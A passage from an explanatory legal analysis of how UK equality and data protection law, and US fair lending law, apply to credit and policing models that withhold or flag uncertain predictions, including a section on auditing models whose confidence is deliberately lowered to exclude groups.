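They are probably right about a model that doesn't use the characteristic, but the lender's position is weaker if the model does use it. Suppose a model uses nationality, which the Act treats as part of race, and an applicant's prediction is hidden. If changing only her nationality, to British, would make the prediction visible, she could argue that it was hidden because of her nationality. She would still have to show that hiding it was less favourable treatment.

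### Indirect discrimination

Indirect discrimination is the more likely claim. In a 2017 judgment published on the National Archives website, the Supreme Court describes it as covering rules that do not target people with a protected characteristic but still put them at a disadvantage. The applicant has to identify a rule and show the disadvantage. The lender can then try to justify the rule.

The rule is easy to identify, because the lender withholds every prediction whose entropy reaches the threshold. The applicant must then show that the rule puts people who share her characteristic at a "particular disadvantage" compared with others, and that it does the same to her. Sargeant and colleagues identify three disadvantages in the credit example: more frequent manual review, longer waits, and greater dependence on which officer gets the file. They think this difference in process is enough,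 even without proof that the group gets more refusals.

A lender would probably contest this step. If an officer decides every application anyway, hiding a prediction causes delay only if uncertain cases go to a slower team or take officers more time. Officers might also be more generous than the model, which could benefit the group with more hidden predictions. An applicant would therefore have a much stronger case with figures on waiting times or refusals than with evidence only that the lender hid her group's predictions more often.

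Since January 2024, the Equality Act 2010 has also protected people outside the disadvantaged group who suffer substantively the same disadvantage. If a threshold mainly affects recent immigrants because their credit histories are short, a British citizen who has just returned from ten years abroad might be able to claim as well.

Disabled applicants have another possible claim that doesn't depend on group statistics. The Act prohibits unfavourable treatment because of something that arises from a person's disability, unless the lender can justify it or could not reasonably have known about the disability. Someone who missed payments during a long stay in hospital might argue that the missed payments made the model uncertain and so delayed her loan.

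### Justifying the threshold

The lender has a defence if the threshold is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Preventing wrongful refusals based on uncertain predictions is plausibly a legitimate aim, but the lender would need evidence that hiding those predictions reduces mistakes.

Sargeant and colleagues doubt that it does. They cite Angelova and colleagues' finding that most people who overrule an algorithm do worse than it, and describe this as evidence about lenders, but the people in that study were bail judges. The judges had seen the algorithm's recommendation before rejecting it, so their situation was closer to selective friction than to selective abstention. The study gives reason to distrust human overrides, but it does not show how well the judges would have done without a recommendation.

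The lender must also consider less discriminatory alternatives. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recalibrating the model, setting separate thresholds for different groups, or using selective friction. The lender could argue that these would be slow or less effective, but it would need evidence.

In an invented example, a lender hides predictions between 20% and 80%, and its model gives 300 applicants from one group a 75% chance of repaying. If 88% of such applicants actually repay, correcting the score to 88% makes all 300 predictions visible. If 75% repay, the score is already right, and recalibration leaves the predictions hidden. Sargeant and colleagues consider the applicant's claim stronger when the disadvantage comes from a calibration error that the lender could have corrected.

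Using separate thresholds requires the lender to know each new applicant's group, and correcting one group's scores may require it too. Either could count as direct discrimination against people treated worse as a result, which the lender could not justify in the same way unless the characteristic was age. Disability is a partial exception, because the Act allows a lender to treat disabled people more favourably than people who aren't disabled. Methods that use group labels only during training would avoid applying openly different rules to new applicants.

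### The public sector equality duty

Private lenders have no general duty to check whether their thresholds affect some groups more than others, but public bodies do. Section 149 of the Equality Act requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity.

In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied this duty to facial recognition. It held that South Wales Police had breached the duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex, and it did not require proof that the software was biased.

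Sargeant and colleagues apply the judgment to predictions of reoffending. West Yorkshire Police, for example, use a commercial system that grades the likelihood as low, medium or high. The force acknowledges in its policy that men and women offend in different patterns, so a model trained mostly on men's records could be unreliable for women. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a public body is unlikely to meet the duty if it buys such a tool without asking the supplier about calibration within groups. It must also keep monitoring the tool once it is in use.

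The same reasoning could extend to abstention rates. The Home Office has considered in general terms how its residence check might affect women and disabled people, but it has not published pass rates for either group. After *Bridges*, a claimant could argue that it has to find out what those rates are, although a court might accept the existing assessment as sufficient.

### Meaningful human involvement

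The UK's main data protection law, the UK GDPR, used to prohibit software from making significant decisions about people on its own, with three exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this rule from 5 February 2026. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions, but tighter restrictions remain for those that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. When a decision is solely automated, the organisation must:

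- give the person information about it
- let them make representations
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest it

A decision counts as solely automated only if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define this phrase in detail, but it lets ministers specify cases that do or do not qualify. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person.

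Under this test, a lender can benefit from adding a reviewer who changes nothing. Suppose two lenders use the same model and refuse the same people. One automates the whole process, so its applicants have all four safeguards. The other has an officer glance at each prediction and click "confirm". If that counts as meaningful involvement, the second lender's applicants have none of the four. They also lose the right to meaningful information about the logic involved, which, as Sargeant and colleagues explain, now covers only solely automated decisions. An applicant who suspects indirect discrimination might need that information to discover that the lender uses an uncertainty threshold.

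Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, would close much of this loophole. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026) says that human involvement must be active and "not just a token gesture". The reviewer should assess the decision early enough to affect it, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limitations and risks, and take the relevant data into account. The officer who only clicks "confirm" would clearly fail this test. The requirements apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough.

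The ICO's guidance on automated decisions was not yet final in late 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the consultation closed in May and the ICO planned to publish the final version that summer. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

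Compliance seems to be poor. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Mondaq reports that the ICO also found that many employers using automated recruitment tools were probably making solely automated decisions, and that several did not know or acknowledge this.

Under the draft guidance, selective abstention could give applicants different legal rights. If officers rubber-stamp the predictions they see, those decisions are solely automated and the safeguards apply. When the model abstains, an officer has to make a real decision, so the safeguards don't apply. If the model covered 90% of group A and 60% of group B, then 10% of applicants in A and 40% in B would lack the four safeguards. A human would have decided their cases, but they would have no right under these rules to contest the decision.

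If an organisation automatically refused everyone whose case the model declined, and nobody reviewed the refusals, the safeguards would apply to every refusal. The ICO gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with a significant effect.

### Whether a flag is better than abstention

Sargeant and colleagues prefer selective friction because it keeps everyone in the same process and gives officers more information. They also think it is more likely to count as meaningful human involvement, since the officer sees both the prediction and how reliable it is. But they accept that an officer might ignore the flag and follow the prediction without scrutiny, or treat the flag as a reason to refuse.

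That second reaction can harm one group more than another even if officers are not prejudiced. Suppose the model flags 10% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B, and 1 in 20 flagged applicants loses a loan because of the flag. Then 5 of every 1,000 applicants in group A lose a loan this way, compared with 20 of every 1,000 in group B. The process is the same for both groups only in that everyone's prediction is visible.

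Whether this makes friction worse than abstention depends on what the officers would have done without the prediction. If they would have refused the same people anyway, the flag has done no extra harm. In Bondi and colleagues' wildlife experiment, people who knew that the model had deferred did worse when they also saw its prediction. The difference was small and the task was very different from lending, but the result favours abstention. A lender that found the same effect among its own officers could argue that friction was not an adequate alternative.

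The US case *State v Loomis* (2016) is a rough precedent for warnings. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing as long as the score was not the only basis for the decision and each report carried five written warnings. One was that studies had raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately classed minority offenders as high risk. Critics argued that the warnings would achieve little, because judges have limited ability to evaluate such a tool and a score tends to influence anyone who has seen it. A flag that appears only on uncertain predictions is more informative than a standard warning on every report, but it could also lose its effect if officers see it constantly.

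Sargeant and colleagues recommend logging each prediction's entropy, whether the system flagged or hid the prediction, and whether and why the person agreed with it. They think requiring reasons is probably the best protection against rubber-stamping. Combined with data on applicants' groups, the log would show whether officers refuse flagged applicants from one group more often than similar ones from another. Researchers still need to find out which kinds of record improve decisions, and the legal case for friction is currently stronger than the evidence that it works.

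### Abstention designed to exclude people

An organisation could also use abstention to disguise deliberate discrimination. It could make a model produce low confidence scores for people it did not want to serve, leave them in a slow queue, and blame the model's uncertainty. Doing this because of their race would be direct discrimination, but the people affected would have to prove why their scores were low.

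A good test of whether a model understates its confidence for a group is how often its low-confidence predictions for that group are correct. If it reports 60% confidence for 500 members of the group and is right about 450 of them, its confidence is far too low. A high abstention rate is not enough to prove this, because genuine uncertainty can produce the same rate.

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check of this kind, which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy on a reference dataset. The proposal also uses cryptographic proofs to show that the reported scores come from the model in use, without revealing how the model works (*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, 2025).

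An auditor would still need a reference dataset with enough people like those the organisation is excluding. If the organisation targets only recent immigrants in one city, for example, an average over all immigrants could hide their scores. The auditor would also need the correct answers, and a lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Even a clear failure shows only that the scores are too low, not that anyone lowered them on purpose. This matters less for a claim of indirect discrimination, which doesn't require proof of intent. A lender would also find it hard to justify withholding predictions as unreliable when they were 90% accurate.

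### Lending law in the United States

US lenders now face weaker federal rules on unintentional discrimination. Since 1977, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had referred to an "effects test", also called disparate impact, which resembles indirect discrimination (NCLC, a consumer law organisation). In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule removing the test from 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may disagree with the bureau's interpretation of the Act, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicts lawsuits that could take years. The rule leaves the Fair Housing Act and state disparate impact laws unchanged, according to KPMG (2026). A mortgage applicant may therefore still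 be able to challenge an uncertainty threshold under federal law, while someone refused a credit card may have to rely on state law.
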